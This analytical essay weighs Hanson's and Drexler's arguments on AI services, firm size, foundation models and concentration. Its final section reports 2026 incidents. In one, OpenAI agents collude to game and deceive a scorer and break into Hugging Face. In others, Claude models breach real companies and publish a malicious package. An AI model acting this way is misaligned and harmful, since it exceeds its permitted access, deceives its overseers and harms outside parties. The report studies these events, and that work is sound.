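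The evidence on concentration gives his claim only partial support. An unsigned comment under *How Lumpy AI Services?* puts concentration "modestly higher than in 1960", without giving figures. Studies of American industries have generally found that the largest firms' share of national sales has grown since about 1980, and economists disagree about whether these firms won customers by being more efficient or faced too little competition. This is far from a single monopolist in every industry, so Marx and Engels have been wrong so far. But the evidence does little to reassure someone who worries about a handful of very large firms, which might be few enough to matter for AI risk.

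### Do the same limits apply to copies of one program?

The economics of the firm is about people, who communicate poorly, want different things and can only be in one place at a time. Hadfield and Koh argue that the limits on the growth of human firms seem intrinsic to humans but not to AI. If they are right, someone could accept everything Hanson says about firms and still expect AI to operate in much larger units.

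Copies differ most from employees in how they communicate. People know more than they can put into words, and training a new specialist takes years, but a developer can give a skill to another copy of a program as quickly as the software downloads. If copies could pass on instructions perfectly, the loss of control in Williamson's model would disappear and a hierarchy could have any number of levels. Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of one AI executive, which report everything they learn to a central version. He gives this description only a 25 percent chance of being roughly right. Copies would start to differ once they did different work, since one that had spent a month negotiating with a supplier would know things the others did not. Sharing and using that knowledge takes computing power, so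 communication between copies would still use resources, though probably far fewer than communication between people does.

Incentives are more complicated. Firms spend heavily on getting employees to work for the firm's goals and not just their own. Developers might avoid much of that expense by designing AI systems that never shirk. However, copies of one program don't automatically share a goal. If a company tells each of a hundred copies to maximise its own department's sales, they may fight over the budget much as human managers do. Hadfield and Koh also stress that developers cannot be sure what goals their systems have ended up with. Even if the copies agreed perfectly with each other, that would not help an owner whose goals they did not share. Patel expects this problem to get worse at the top of the firm, where AI managers would know almost everything about the business and shareholders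 would know almost nothing.

Contracts matter less inside a single firm, where an owner can reassign the work. But AI could also make it easier for separate firms to trade. AI agents could compare suppliers and negotiate terms at very little cost, and they might even read each other's source code before agreeing. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2004 result by Moshe Tennenholtz on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If each player submits a program that can read the other's, both can cooperate even when they play only once, because a program can commit to cooperating only with programs that will cooperate in return. Human negotiators have no equally good way of showing what they will do.

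AI could lower the cost of both making and buying, and models differ on which will fall further. *The Headless Firm* predicts that in fast-moving fields the cost of trading will fall faster than the cost of control, so firms will break up. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge or split. In that model, the economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few that operate across many industries, as it gets cheaper for one firm to maintain many abilities and as different markets come to need similar ones. Neither model settles the matter, because nobody yet knows how quickly the two costs will fall relative to each other.

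Some limits would remain even if copies cooperated perfectly. Patel, following the writer Gwern Branwen, argues that internal planning has to be checked against some outside measure of success. Markets provide one through profit and loss, and a firm that has absorbed all its suppliers and customers would lose much of that feedback. Someone also has to answer for the work, and *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) points out that the organisation running a model may not hold the evidence needed to defend the model's output. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, unlike a diverse workforce. Hadfield and Koh mention the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when about $1 trillion of value vanished from financial markets in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse. A careful buyer would want a second opinion from a different system, which is one of Drexler's reasons for expecting competing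 services.

Theory therefore supports Hanson's analogy better than history does. The make-or-buy reasoning applies to AI as well as to people, but it predicts limits on firm size only when coordination costs rise with size. The failure of Marx and Engels's prediction shows how those costs affected human organisations, but it is much weaker evidence about copies of one program.

The analogy also confuses owners with systems. A firm's boundary marks what it owns, which can include thousands of separate programs. Thousands of firms can also rent copies of one program, as has become common since 2019. Such a market would have many buyers and competing products. Economists who counted firms would see no concentration among the buyers, even though the same program was making decisions throughout the market.

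### Modular programs and end-to-end training

Hanson's other precedent comes from programming. A beginner tends to write a program as one large piece, in which any part may affect any other. A program with 100 parts then has 4,950 pairs that might interfere with each other. A more experienced programmer might divide the parts into ten modules of ten and let the modules communicate only through agreed interfaces. That leaves 450 pairs within modules and 45 pairs of modules, a tenth as many connections in total. Drexler regards modularity as perhaps the most fundamental principle in software engineering, and he expects it to hold for superintelligent systems too.

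Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought that machine learning had broken with this history. In the review that Hanson quotes, Shah argued from deep learning's record that a system trained end to end will outperform a structured one wherever such training is possible. End-to-end training means training the whole system together to turn raw input into the final result. For example, a structured speech recogniser might have separate stages for identifying sounds, assembling words and checking grammar, while an end-to-end system learns its own intermediate steps from recordings and transcripts. Shah said that end-to-end training had already beaten structured approaches in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be doing the same in robotics. He agreed with Drexler that services would come first, because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computing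 power. But he expected a single AGI agent to outperform the services at most tasks once someone could build one.

His argument weakens the main reason for modularity. Programmers divide a program into modules because they have to understand how its parts affect each other, but a training process adjusts enormous numbers of connections without anyone having to understand them.

McCluskey also thought that modularity mattered less in machine learning, but he drew a more cautious conclusion because developers usually combine machine learning with ordinary software, which still benefits from modules. He quoted a 2015 Google paper which found that machine learning code is only a small fraction of a real machine learning product, and that the infrastructure around it is vast. He also suspected that research papers make AI look more monolithic than it is, because they focus on one new technique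 at a time.

In his report, Drexler replies to arguments like Shah's. He accepts that end-to-end training works very well on particular tasks, but he doubts that developers could train one system this way to do everything. They would have to find inputs, outputs and a measure of success that suited driving, conversation and AI research at once. He also thinks specialised training can teach a system about things it would rarely meet in use. Children often chase balls in playgrounds but rarely on roads, so a car trained only on roads may not learn to expect it. The car would do better to draw on a separate model of human behaviour.

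He adds that systems trained as a whole can divide up the work by themselves. In a translation system that Noam Shazeer and colleagues described in 2017, one component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks chosen from thousands. During training, the networks came to handle different aspects of grammar and meaning. This is good evidence for specialisation but weaker evidence for separate services, because the networks all belonged to one system and nobody had designed the division of labour between them.

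### Tasks that do not divide

Richard Ngo, who also writes on AI safety, based his main objection on that difference in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He accepted that an advanced AI would have parts, but doubted that humans could choose those parts, or even understand them, without making the system much less competitive. He wrote that if any useful piece of computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and nobody would think that made a person harmless.

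He argued that many tasks do not divide neatly, using his own essay as an example. While writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise that impression as he went and draw on wide background knowledge. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. Human teams that write long documents together usually rely on a few people who understand the whole.

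Ngo also thought that overlapping abilities would push services to merge. People use mostly the same mental faculties for everything they do. If a legal service and a medical service both need to read closely, remember a case and reason about what people want, training those abilities twice is wasteful. If the merged system could also learn new tasks as fast as a human does, it would not need retraining for each one, and Ngo argued that it would then look like the kind of AGI that people worry about. Drexler's model allows for a less drastic solution, in which many services share a component for reading or for predicting human approval. Nobody in 2019 could answer the engineering question of whether this would work as well as one integrated system.

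Something also has to coordinate the services, which in the cancer example means deciding which experiments to run next and which results justify changing the plan. Ngo thought that an AI doing this job would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to work on plans of any length. If it developed goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. He guessed that Drexler would divide this AI into bounded services too, which would return them to their disagreement about how well such divisions work. Ngo summed up the problem as a dilemma in which powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

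Companies might not keep human supervisors either. Ngo argued that if a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, the company has no reason to retain the executive. It may then consolidate its AI systems and give them an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler expected senior people to keep their authority. Strategic decisions seldom have to be as fast as those in missile defence or financial trading, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer a human a list of excellent options. That seems right, but it is less reassuring if rivals that don't wait for a human to choose do noticeably better. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that an AI with a goal like maximising shareholder value would be dangerous, and considered it a more relevant threat than the others.

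Much of this debate conflates how a system is built with how far its goals reach. A translation network trained end to end does a bounded job even though it may be impossible to understand, while a system of separate modules could pursue an unlimited goal if the module in charge had one. The successes in vision and language that Shah cited show that systems without human-designed stages can perform better. But those systems all did bounded tasks, so they aren't evidence that systems with open-ended goals perform better. Ngo's argument about chief executives does concern goals, but it depends on how firms behave under competition, which is the kind of evidence Hanson wanted people to use.

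### Did the critics ignore the past?

The three reviewers gave little weight to the history of software and business, but Shah and Ngo used other precedents. Shah relied on the recent history of machine learning, where end-to-end systems had repeatedly beaten structured ones. Ngo pointed out that the only general intelligence we know, the human species, consists of individuals who pursue open-ended goals. Only McCluskey appealed to the novelty of the situation.

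The main disagreement is over which past cases to use as the reference class for AI. Hanson replied that particular kinds of systems have become more or less integrated many times in history, and that these changes reveal little about any huge global trend. This objection has some merit, because by 2019 end-to-end training had outperformed other methods for less than a decade and in only a few fields. But those fields resembled future AI more closely than payroll software did. Ngo's precedent, human evolution, is a single case, and it was not shaped by what customers would buy.

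McCluskey also suggested that people might underestimate Drexler's model because decentralised systems are hard to picture. Many people, for example, accepted that markets work better than central planning only after communism collapsed. This explanation does not involve distance, so the failed replication of construal level theory does not affect it. McCluskey had little confidence in the explanation, because Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, two leading proponents of the single-agent picture, did not seem prone to underestimate markets. Hanson called it "crazy cultish" to let the question depend on how well two particular people resist bias.

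McCluskey said more than the others about what evidence would change his mind. He proposed self-driving cars as a test of modularity. He expected the main driving software to combine more than ten independently trained machine learning modules if Drexler was right, and fewer than ten if Drexler was wrong. He did a quick search but couldn't determine which was true in 2019. He also suggested a warning sign. If developers found they had to give their systems broad, open-ended goals to compete, that would show that something was wrong with the services model and that the danger was high. He was about 50 percent confident that AI services and normal vigilance would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe.

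## What happened next: foundation models and the firms that make them

OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early large language model, on 14 February 2019, the same day Hanson published his complaint. Drexler's report on AI services, published a few weeks earlier, did not discuss the kind of system that GPT-2 would lead to, which now underlies most AI products.

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts cheaply to many tasks. Training begins with pretraining, in which a neural network processes an enormous quantity of text and predicts each fragment from the ones before it. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the network's connections to make the correct fragment more probable. Developers measure progress by the pretraining loss:

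loss = average of −log *p*

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of log 2, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. The text includes chemistry papers, court rulings and computer programs, so a model has to learn something about each to reach a low loss.

Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that in this stage models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. Jared Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Customers can then fine-tune the finished model, which means training it a little more on examples of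 their own work, or give it written instructions.

### Barnett's trillion-dollar example

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argued that foundation models had made Drexler's picture of AI development outdated. The report had led him to expect that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, starting with the tasks that were cheapest to automate, though he allowed that Drexler may not have meant this. Automation would then spread gradually. Training a new model for each task makes sense while training is cheap, but it becomes very wasteful once a single model needs a huge amount of computing.

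Barnett asked readers to suppose that automating any one task, such as translating, stacking boxes or driving, costs $1 trillion. Alternatively, a developer could spend $999 billion on a general model and then adapt it to each task for $1 billion. If *B* is the budget, *c* the cost of automating a task separately, *F* the cost of the general model and *a* the cost of each adaptation, the number of tasks automated is

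separately: *B* / *c*

with a general model: (*B* − *F*) / *a*

| Budget | Tasks automated separately | Tasks automated with a general model |
|---|---|---|
| $999 billion | 0 | 0 |
| $1 trillion | 1 | 1 |
| $1.1 trillion | 1 | 101 |
| $2 trillion | 2 | 1,001 |

The first task costs the same to automate in both cases, but the next trillion dollars automates one more task in one case and a thousand more in the other. Barnett concluded that the economy could go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything, in one big lump of innovation, the opposite of what Hanson predicted. But Barnett did not expect this jump to lead to foom.

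The sudden jump in this example depends on the assumption that the general model is useless until the developer has spent the full $999 billion. Suppose instead that the model comes in ten generations, each costing $100 billion and able to take on another hundred tasks at $1 billion per task. The total for a thousand tasks is still $2 trillion, but every $200 billion automates another hundred, so there is no jump. Sharing the training cost makes automation much cheaper in both versions, but automation is sudden only if the model becomes useful all at once.

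Barnett saw this difficulty himself, since GPT-4 was more general than GPT-3, which was more general than GPT-2. He guessed that a developer would need between 100,000 and 10 billion times more training compute (the number of operations used in training) to get from a model that can barely automate a few valuable tasks to one that can automate nearly everything. Better algorithms can replace part of that increase, because they achieve the same ability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that they improve efficiency about sixfold a year. At that rate, with no growth in compute, the smaller factor would take about six and a half years and the larger about thirteen. Those periods are long for a jump, but much shorter than the centuries Hanson had estimated from past rates of progress.

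Barnett also expected the AI industry to be highly concentrated, because only a few firms could afford to train the best models. He thought a firm using a hundredth of the leader's compute would have almost no customers. Most important AI systems would therefore be built on a few base models, and a fault in one could spread through the economy. Having so few developers might also make the industry easier to control. He credited Drexler with foreseeing that there would be millions of AIs and no single system acting as one entity, and that developers would still be using deep learning.

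### A few models behind many products

Barnett was largely right about the base models. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts hundreds of AI startups that have raised $100 million or more, but only five companies that have been able to spend the billions needed to develop a cutting-edge model. It describes two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, as setting the pace for everyone else. The make-or-buy reasoning that Hanson's side applied to firms predicts this outcome, because almost every company will buy a product if making it has a fixed cost of billions of dollars.

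General models have also moved into work that, in Drexler's picture, would go to specialised services. Second Thoughts notes that the same models answer questions, summarise documents, write software and prepare presentations. Each of these is still a bounded job done for a client, as Drexler expected.

Concentration looks weaker when measured by hardware. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most resources had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google and Meta together owned about a third of it, but much of that went to cloud customers and to tasks such as recommending posts, leaving perhaps 15 percent for their AI laboratories. The rest of the world's chips could train or run other developers' models.

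Developers also sell models in several sizes. Barnett had expected this, because a very general model is expensive to run and a customer who only needs translations would prefer something smaller. Anthropic's range goes from Haiku through Sonnet and Opus to Fable. These differ in size and price, but each is a generalist, so the market has divided mainly by how much ability a buyer wants to pay for. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says that cheaper models can do many routine tasks well enough at as little as a fiftieth of the cost of the best models.

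Many of those cheaper models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained connections for anyone to download and modify. The leading ones are Chinese, and Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on them. OpenAI faces competition that Marx and Engels's monopolist did not, because a customer who dislikes its terms can go elsewhere and even keep a copy of a model that no supplier can withdraw.

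### How far behind the followers are

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the leading American firms only a few months apart, Inc. Russia reports.

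These averages combine different stages of a cycle. SemiAnalysis divides the history of language models into periods of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and finds that one laboratory jumps ahead at the start of each. The others then work out what it did and close the gap. The industry would therefore look like a near-monopoly just after a jump and like an ordinary competitive market a year later.

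Release dates may also understate how far behind the followers are, because American companies often use their strongest models internally for months before selling them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the Chinese lag for this reason.

One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. It reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to further train one of Alibaba's models. The team could reuse the answers without paying for them again.

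Distillation cannot copy all of the teacher model's abilities, and the student model's developer still needs a lot of computing power. Accounts differ on how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason. Two people who know the Chinese developers' operations called it one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

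ChinaTalk reports that the think tank IFP has tried to estimate how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories catch up. According to IFP, leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, judging by how ability has grown with compute in the past. IFP estimates that distillation recovers about six and a half of those months, which would explain why the measured gap is only about seven. The evidence is thin and comes partly from a few distillation experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

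If IFP is right, many of the rival companies are less independent than they look, because much of what they know comes from the same few models. ChinaTalk compares them to cyclists who ride close behind the leader to save energy. Besides distilling, they learn from published techniques and buy training data after the price has fallen. If the American laboratories slowed down, the Chinese ones would probably slow down too. Having a shared source does not make the models one agent. Showing that they actually work together would require evidence about their behaviour.

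The leaders are trying to stop the copying. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic's early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it still expects attackers to find ways around them. Rivals can also learn a lot from what an AI agent does on a customer's own computer, such as editing files and running tests, and hiding the reasoning does little to conceal those actions. If the safeguards hold, the gap should widen towards 13 months over the next year or two, which would help check IFP's estimate.

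### Does the cost of training keep rivals out?

IFP's figures imply a simple rule. Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, so if those are worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. Without any copying, a laboratory whose rival has *R* times as much compute would be behind by roughly

lag in months = 3.25 × log₂ *R*

A company with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 11 months behind, and one with a hundredth would be about 22 months behind. Barnett thought a firm with a hundredth would lose nearly all its customers. In December 2026 it would be offering something like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and Barnett is probably right that few people would choose that for difficult work. But a huge advantage in spending gives a lead of months, and real followers are nowhere near 22 months behind.

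Training may also cost less than outsiders assumed. Kaplan's article of 4 December 2026 disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, many of them with considerably fewer. He also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost around $140 million. Thousands of companies could raise that much. The estimate is consistent with an earlier message from Anthropic, relayed by Willison (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used fewer than 10²⁶ operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

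Kaplan's statement covers most of the models, so the largest could be exceptions. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest Claude models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

Even so, $140 million is far less than the billions that Second Thoughts says it costs to develop a leading model. The final training run is only part of that cost. A laboratory also pays for researchers, data, practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and the experiments, including failed ones, that it uses to decide what to train. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that experiments are harder to run with less compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in remarks covered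 by IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that many recent gains came from better algorithms, but that compute remained important to the research that finds them.

Barnett's account of the main barrier to entry therefore looks too simple. A newcomer can afford to train a model, and each year the same ability takes about a sixth of the compute it took the year before. But a newcomer can't easily buy the leaders' knowledge of how to train the next model. Second Thoughts observes that Meta, one of the few companies able to spend billions, had not produced a cutting-edge general-purpose model by the spring of 2026.

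A different barrier may be forming, because the leading firms now use their own AI to improve their AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks in 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason and guessed that help from AI was responsible, but it warned that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade.

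This matters for the old argument about Engelbart, whose better tools never gave his team a dominant position. Anthropic's tools do some of the inventing, and its researchers can use a new model before any competitor sees it. Yudkowsky thought this kind of feedback would let one project pull away. So far it has doubled one company's pace, and other developers have similar tools, which is far from foom. If followers start to fall further behind even though they can still distil and copy, that would be a reason to treat this feedback as a more serious barrier than the price of chips.

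### How much structure capable systems have

Hanson's other argument against a unified AI was that broad abilities need a lot of internal structure. He and Yudkowsky had already disagreed about this in October 2017, when DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both, learned only by playing against itself, and passed human level within three days. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side, since a simpler design had produced a stronger player (*AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, 2017).

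Hanson replied that computer science has always had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list, but that programmers still solve most problems with complicated combinations of those tools. He accepted that AlphaGo Zero was a valuable new tool but doubted that it was close to the last one needed. Another commenter suggested that it would support Yudkowsky's view if AI systems grew steadily more capable without growing more complex, and Hanson agreed that this was the kind of evidence that mattered.

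Language models have since supplied much of it. Nearly all of them use the transformer, a design that repeats one type of layer many times. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 such layers, and a programmer can write out the whole design in a few hundred lines of code. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting under Yudkowsky's post some years later, observed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had repeated the AlphaGo Zero result, because an off-the-shelf transformer with plenty of compute beat many specialised programs. This is better evidence than a game of Go, since language covers a wide range of tasks. Newer models often divide the work among many small networks, like the translation system that Drexler cited, but training still determines what each one does.

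Finished models are more complicated because they also go through a second stage of training, reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a summary of Kaplan's article, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a pretraining loss of about 0.904, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, and scored 137. So reinforcement learning improved the results more than better pretraining did. It also relies on large collections of practice tasks, and ChinaTalk notes that laboratories pay a premium for the newest ones. A general model's ability therefore comes partly from many separate lessons, which is close to Hanson's view that progress needs many small contributions. Barnett's arithmetic still holds, because one model learns from all the tasks and every customer shares the cost.

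The same numbers are also slight evidence against Hanson's view. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. Training models to reason at length, which separates o1 from GPT-4o, is plausibly such an innovation, though the other laboratories soon learned to do it too.

Agents have still more structure. Second Thoughts describes how "harnesses" around a model such as Claude divide a large project into tasks the model can handle one at a time. A harness is ordinary software with recognisable parts. Hanson was right that broad systems would have such parts, but a single general model can do the job of nearly all of them.

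### Half a million lines in eleven days

Hanson's remark about beginning programmers implies that large programs remain hard to build, even with clever tools. In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Rust prevents many of the memory errors that had been making Bun crash. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and the new version was ready to merge in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, but there is some outside evidence that the new version works. Willison (2026) examined a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found signs that it was already running on the new version.

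The method depended heavily on dividing up the work. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Claude then prepared a table of how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner tested the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation and at least two others looked for errors. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, because Sumner had found that a copy tends to favour code it wrote.

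Two minutes into the full run, the copies began to interfere with each other. They shared one working folder, and some ran commands that hid or erased the others' changes. Sumner banned those commands and split the work among four folders, with 16 copies in each. Software teams often face this problem and solve it in similar ways. The 64 copies also needed clear boundaries and rules for sharing, even though they were all the same model.

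The port finished about 33 times as fast as Sumner estimated a human team would. It saved proportionally less money, since Claude's work cost around $165,000 at list prices, while three engineers at, say, $250,000 a year would have cost $750,000. Sumner knows of 19 faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed, and says the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one.

This result is mixed for Hanson. Large software did need structure, but that need no longer made the work slow, and Claude produced part of the structure itself. Ngo had doubted that humans could choose the parts of an advanced AI system without making it less competitive, but Sumner chose most of the roles here and the system was still fast.

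However, translation is an unusually favourable case. Sumner kept Bun's existing architecture, so programmers had already made the hard decisions about how to divide it. He also had a test suite that did not depend on the programming language and made more than a million checks, which Claude could use to find out whether each part worked. Someone designing a new program of that size would have to work out both the architecture and the tests, the parts of large software that experienced programmers have most often found difficult.

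## When AI systems go wrong: local accidents or joint action

The 64 copies of Claude that translated Bun worked together because Sumner had set them up to. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI began working together even though OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of them went on to attack another company. (An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running programs.) Hanson had argued years earlier that failures of AI control would mostly be local accidents, and the incidents of 2026 are the first serious test of that argument.

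### Hanson's case for local failures

Hanson made the argument in *An Outside View of AI Control*, a 2017 blog post. He imagined a mostly peaceful future without foom in which software does almost every job, and he used past control problems as a guide to controlling that software.

Hanson began with the division of labour. Human workers do their tasks and also work out how to do them better, which to do first and how to divide them up. Software doesn't have to combine these jobs, so he expected most programs to have narrow tasks. A narrow program may do its task badly, or an enemy may take it over. But he thought that, except in the case of weapons, a program would do little extra harm by doing its task very well, even if nobody understood how it worked.

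People who worry about AI risk mostly fear a different failure, in which a system very effectively pursues a badly specified goal. Hanson thought this danger was concentrated in tasks of wide scope, such as investment, management, law and government. He used human organisations as a precedent. A firm or government agency can drift until it exists mainly to perpetuate itself, and it mainly hurts those who founded it or take part in it. Similarly, investors might lose their money if an AI made a firm's key decisions, and people who let an AI choose their dates might go on bad ones. Those who rely on a system suffer when it fails, so they have a reason to keep it under control.

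Hanson also argued that people learn to control things mainly by watching real versions go wrong. Someone trying a thousand years ago to work out how to control a complex modern firm would have achieved little, and it wasn't too late to start once such firms existed. Late changes cost more because designs become entrenched, but he thought people would pay for them if control mattered enough. In 2017 he thought advanced AI was several centuries away, so he saw no urgent need to study how to control it. He suggested saving the money for later or improving general institutions such as the law.

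His 2023 Quillette article, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, added competition and liability to the argument. He wrote that many organisations supply AI systems and that the best system in each area has many rivals nearly as good, so suppliers have to give customers what they want. He said suppliers also monitor and test their systems in great detail, because testing is cheap and they are liable for damage. He compared the worst failures to military coups and to managers stealing from a firm's owners, neither of which usually threatens the rest of the world. Where a failure might hurt outsiders more than the supplier, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

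### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI measured how well its models could hack by giving tens of thousands of agents tasks from a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into that way, so many agents had a task that was unintentionally impossible.

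The fullest account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. They found that agents given impossible tasks had looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for one another. On 8 July one agent posted a request for help. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

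The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and OpenAI's scoring would have accepted it. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they started large joint projects to deceive the scorer. They thought they might learn how it worked from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and on 11 July hundreds of agents began working to break into the platform.

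METR had AI systems label the motives of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest. The systems labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping the other agents. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

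According to OpenAI, the agents ran code inside Hugging Face's production systems, saw credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure, but the company says its customers' data was not affected.

### Four incidents with Claude

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. In July, Anthropic described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and in September it reported a fourth. In all four, Anthropic had asked Claude to capture a flag from a made-up target and told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open.

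- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public store of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all of them apparently run by security firms that check new software. Mythos 5 then entered one firm's database.
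- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

In July Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told Claude that nothing was real. It withdrew that reading in September. Its researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged that 79 percent of it came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly reached that conclusion for only about 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic now blames recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets the task continue. It found no sign that Claude had any goal beyond the assigned task or tried to conceal its actions.

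### Four meanings of "one entity"

Someone might call a group of AI systems one entity for four reasons. The systems may be copies of the same model, or they may have the same goal. They may coordinate by exchanging information and adjusting their actions to one another. Or they may have a lasting common purpose that survives the end of a task and the replacement of individual agents. Only a group with a lasting common purpose comes close to the single AI that Hanson thinks people imagine.

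| Incident | Same model | Same goal | Coordination | Lasting common purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 95% ran one model | Mostly: to pass their own tasks by fooling the scorer | Yes | Unproven, though some habits lasted |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Yes | Yes | None found | None found |
| Mythos 5, the research model and early Opus 4.6 (one run each) | No | No, each had its own task | None found | None found |

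Sharing a model did not by itself make the agents act together. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of them, so no more than about 6 percent used the message board. The four runs of Opus 4.7 did not have to communicate to attack the same company, because they had the same task and made the same mistake.

About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board did not join the attack on Hugging Face, but few of them seem to have refused. METR counted 533 agents that were active when the attack began, and more than 90 percent of them joined. So at most about 50 of the 500 were active at that point and did not join. The rest had probably stopped running before the attack or arrived after most of it was over. METR describes one agent that judged the attack malicious and decided to take no part in it.

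The agents did coordinate, but clumsily, and they looked more like a hastily formed organisation than a single mind. One agent took over the research of the agent that had started the board, and sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Others developed rules for vetoing plans and controlling shared files. The agents also got in each other's way, and one accidentally impersonated another. A different agent announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections.

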